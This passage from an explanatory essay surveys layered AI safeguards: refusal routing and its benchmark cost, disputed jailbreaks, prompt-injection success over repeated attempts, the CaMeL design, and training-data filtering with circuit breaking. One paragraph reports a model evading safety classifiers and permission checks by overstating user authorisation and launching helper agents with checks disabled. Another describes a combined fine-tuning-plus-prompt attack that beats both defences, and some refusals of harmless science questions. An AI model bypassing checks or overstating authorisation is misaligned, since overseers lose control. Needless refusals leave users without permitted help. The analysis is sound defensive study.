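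These checks mostly burden particular groups of users. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put this at less than 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the requests would be harmless. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the older model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. The safeguards must have caught more than a third of the questions. Across the full set of benchmarks, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 percentage points, so an average can hide a heavy burden on biologists and chemists.

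Sources disagree about whether the safeguards held. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. The dispute is partly about definitions. Any forbidden answer proves that a filter can fail, but Anthropic counts a breach as serious only if it gives real help with causing harm. It describes its cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break.

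Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic had found no evidence of critical-severity jailbreaks.

### Planted instructions and the number of attempts

Attacks on agents that read untrusted text succeed much more often when the attacker gets many attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

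The added safeguards therefore prevented a little over a quarter of the eventual breaches. This is useful, but far less than the tenfold reduction expected from a second check under the multiplication argument. The agent's environment made a bigger difference. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the safeguards.

Newer models resist hijacking far better on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a benchmark that grew out of the hijacking competitions that Dziemian and colleagues described. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table shows how often an attacker found at least one attack that worked.

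| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most results were between 24% and 53%. The testers ran the Claude models without any safeguard designed against planted instructions, so the table mainly measures the agent's own resistance. Fable 5.1, too, was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, with 4.1% after 15 attempts.

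These rates probably make the newer models look more secure than they are. The benchmark uses attacks that people developed against other models and that transferred well, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions because they tend to do worse. It also warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a "false sense of security".

Even a very low breach rate matters if attacks are easy to repeat. Five of Fable 5.1's 7,124 test runs ended in a breach, or about 0.07%. If each email independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 10,000 emails would hijack about seven agents. But, as Anthropic points out, an email that works on one agent may well work on every other agent that uses the same model, so the attacker's results would be closer to all or nothing.

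Claude Code has an input probe and a judge, and Anthropic writes that an attack "would have to defeat both independently". Showing that their misses are independent would require measuring how often the same attack beats both.

Reports on other developers' models show the same gap between simple and realistic attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those delivered through tools and outside content. SecurityWeek reported that, in a test involving email, an attack that keeps revising its text succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google had trained the newer model on such attacks, so the improvement came from a stronger agent rather than an extra check.

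Sometimes the agent itself works around the checks. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. No outside attacker was involved, so tests with hostile emails would not have found the problem.

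### Limiting what untrusted text can do

All of these checks estimate whether something is harmful, and they can be wrong. Another approach accepts that the agent may be fooled and limits what it can do if that happens. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, built such a system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second extracts information from the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

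In the earlier example, a stranger's email contains an order to download a program. The agent's plan to fetch and summarise the morning's messages was complete before any model read that email, so the email can spoil the summary but can't add a download to the plan. If the owner had asked the agent to send a document to an address mentioned in an email, the stranger might try to supply a false address. CaMeL would label the address as coming from an untrusted source, and a rule could block the message or require the owner's approval first.

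The guarantee CaMeL offers doesn't weaken with repeated attempts, because an attacker's ten-thousandth email is no more able to add a step to CaMeL's plan than the first. A filter that misses one attack in a thousand, by contrast, will probably let one through within the first few thousand attack emails.

But CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the software that runs the plan is free of relevant bugs, and somebody has written suitable rules. A rule that lets the agent send files to any address won't stop it from sending them to a false one. If the rules ask for approval too often, the owner may start approving without reading, as Anthropic's paid testers did. CaMeL also doesn't stop an email from producing a false summary, since that involves no forbidden action.

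Security also makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Such a design has the most trouble with tasks in which the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads, such as "do whatever my manager's email asks". The agent can't plan those steps without reading the email, and reading it would let the email's text control the plan.

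### Two defences with different gaps

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can run a copy without the classifiers, so any protection has to be inside the model. Davies reports that such open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword list, which took little compute to apply, flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then examined those more closely. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

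Filtering left a gap because a model can still use information it never learned if an attacker puts it in the prompt. The researchers therefore added circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts on a harmful subject. Circuit breaking helped when the information was in the prompt but failed when an attacker trained the model further. Filtering was strong against further training, so the two techniques complemented each other, much like the pair of detectors that Littlewood and Strigini recommend.

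Two layers that cover each other's gaps can stop each attack on its own and still fail when an attacker uses two in sequence. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attack that first trained the model further and then supplied the information in the prompt. The further training weakened the circuit breaking, and the prompt supplied what the filter had removed.

### Is it enough to reduce the risk?

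Developers argue that layers reduce risk. OpenAI combines a model trained to refuse, classifiers around it, and later analysis of traffic to find and stop abusers. Google lists five defences it added to Gemini, including classifiers for planted instructions, removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. It argues that these defences push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or need more resources. The UK institute's figures partly support this view, since the effort needed to beat some safeguards has risen sharply.

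Critics reply that a high average success rate doesn't make a system secure when the attacker can choose the time, the wording and the number of attempts. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, quotes Schneier as saying "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". On this view, developers should build limits into the surrounding system that hold even if the model is fooled. A filter that usually works isn't enough reason to give an agent private data, untrusted text and the power to act together.

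Much of the disagreement depends on what an attacker risks with each attempt and how much damage one success can do. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot usually has an account, which the company can close, and may need dozens of good answers to get real help from the model, so a filter that stops most attempts can be enough. A stranger who plants instructions in emails has no account to lose and may need only one success to steal a password, so a filter that misses one attempt in 10,000 mostly just makes the stranger send more emails.

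Anthropic argues that its hardest tests give the attacker too much of an advantage, because real attackers don't know the exact setup they face and risk detection with every attempt. This argument is reasonable for an attack on one company's agent but less convincing for a widely used product, which an attacker can install and practise on in private, as malware authors did with antivirus software.

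Limits on untrusted data can't replace filters everywhere, because they assume the user is honest. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the system has no trusted request to build a plan from, so it has to judge what the request means. Even for agents, somebody has to decide which emails the agent may take instructions from and which addresses it may send files to, and a user in a hurry may set those limits too loosely.
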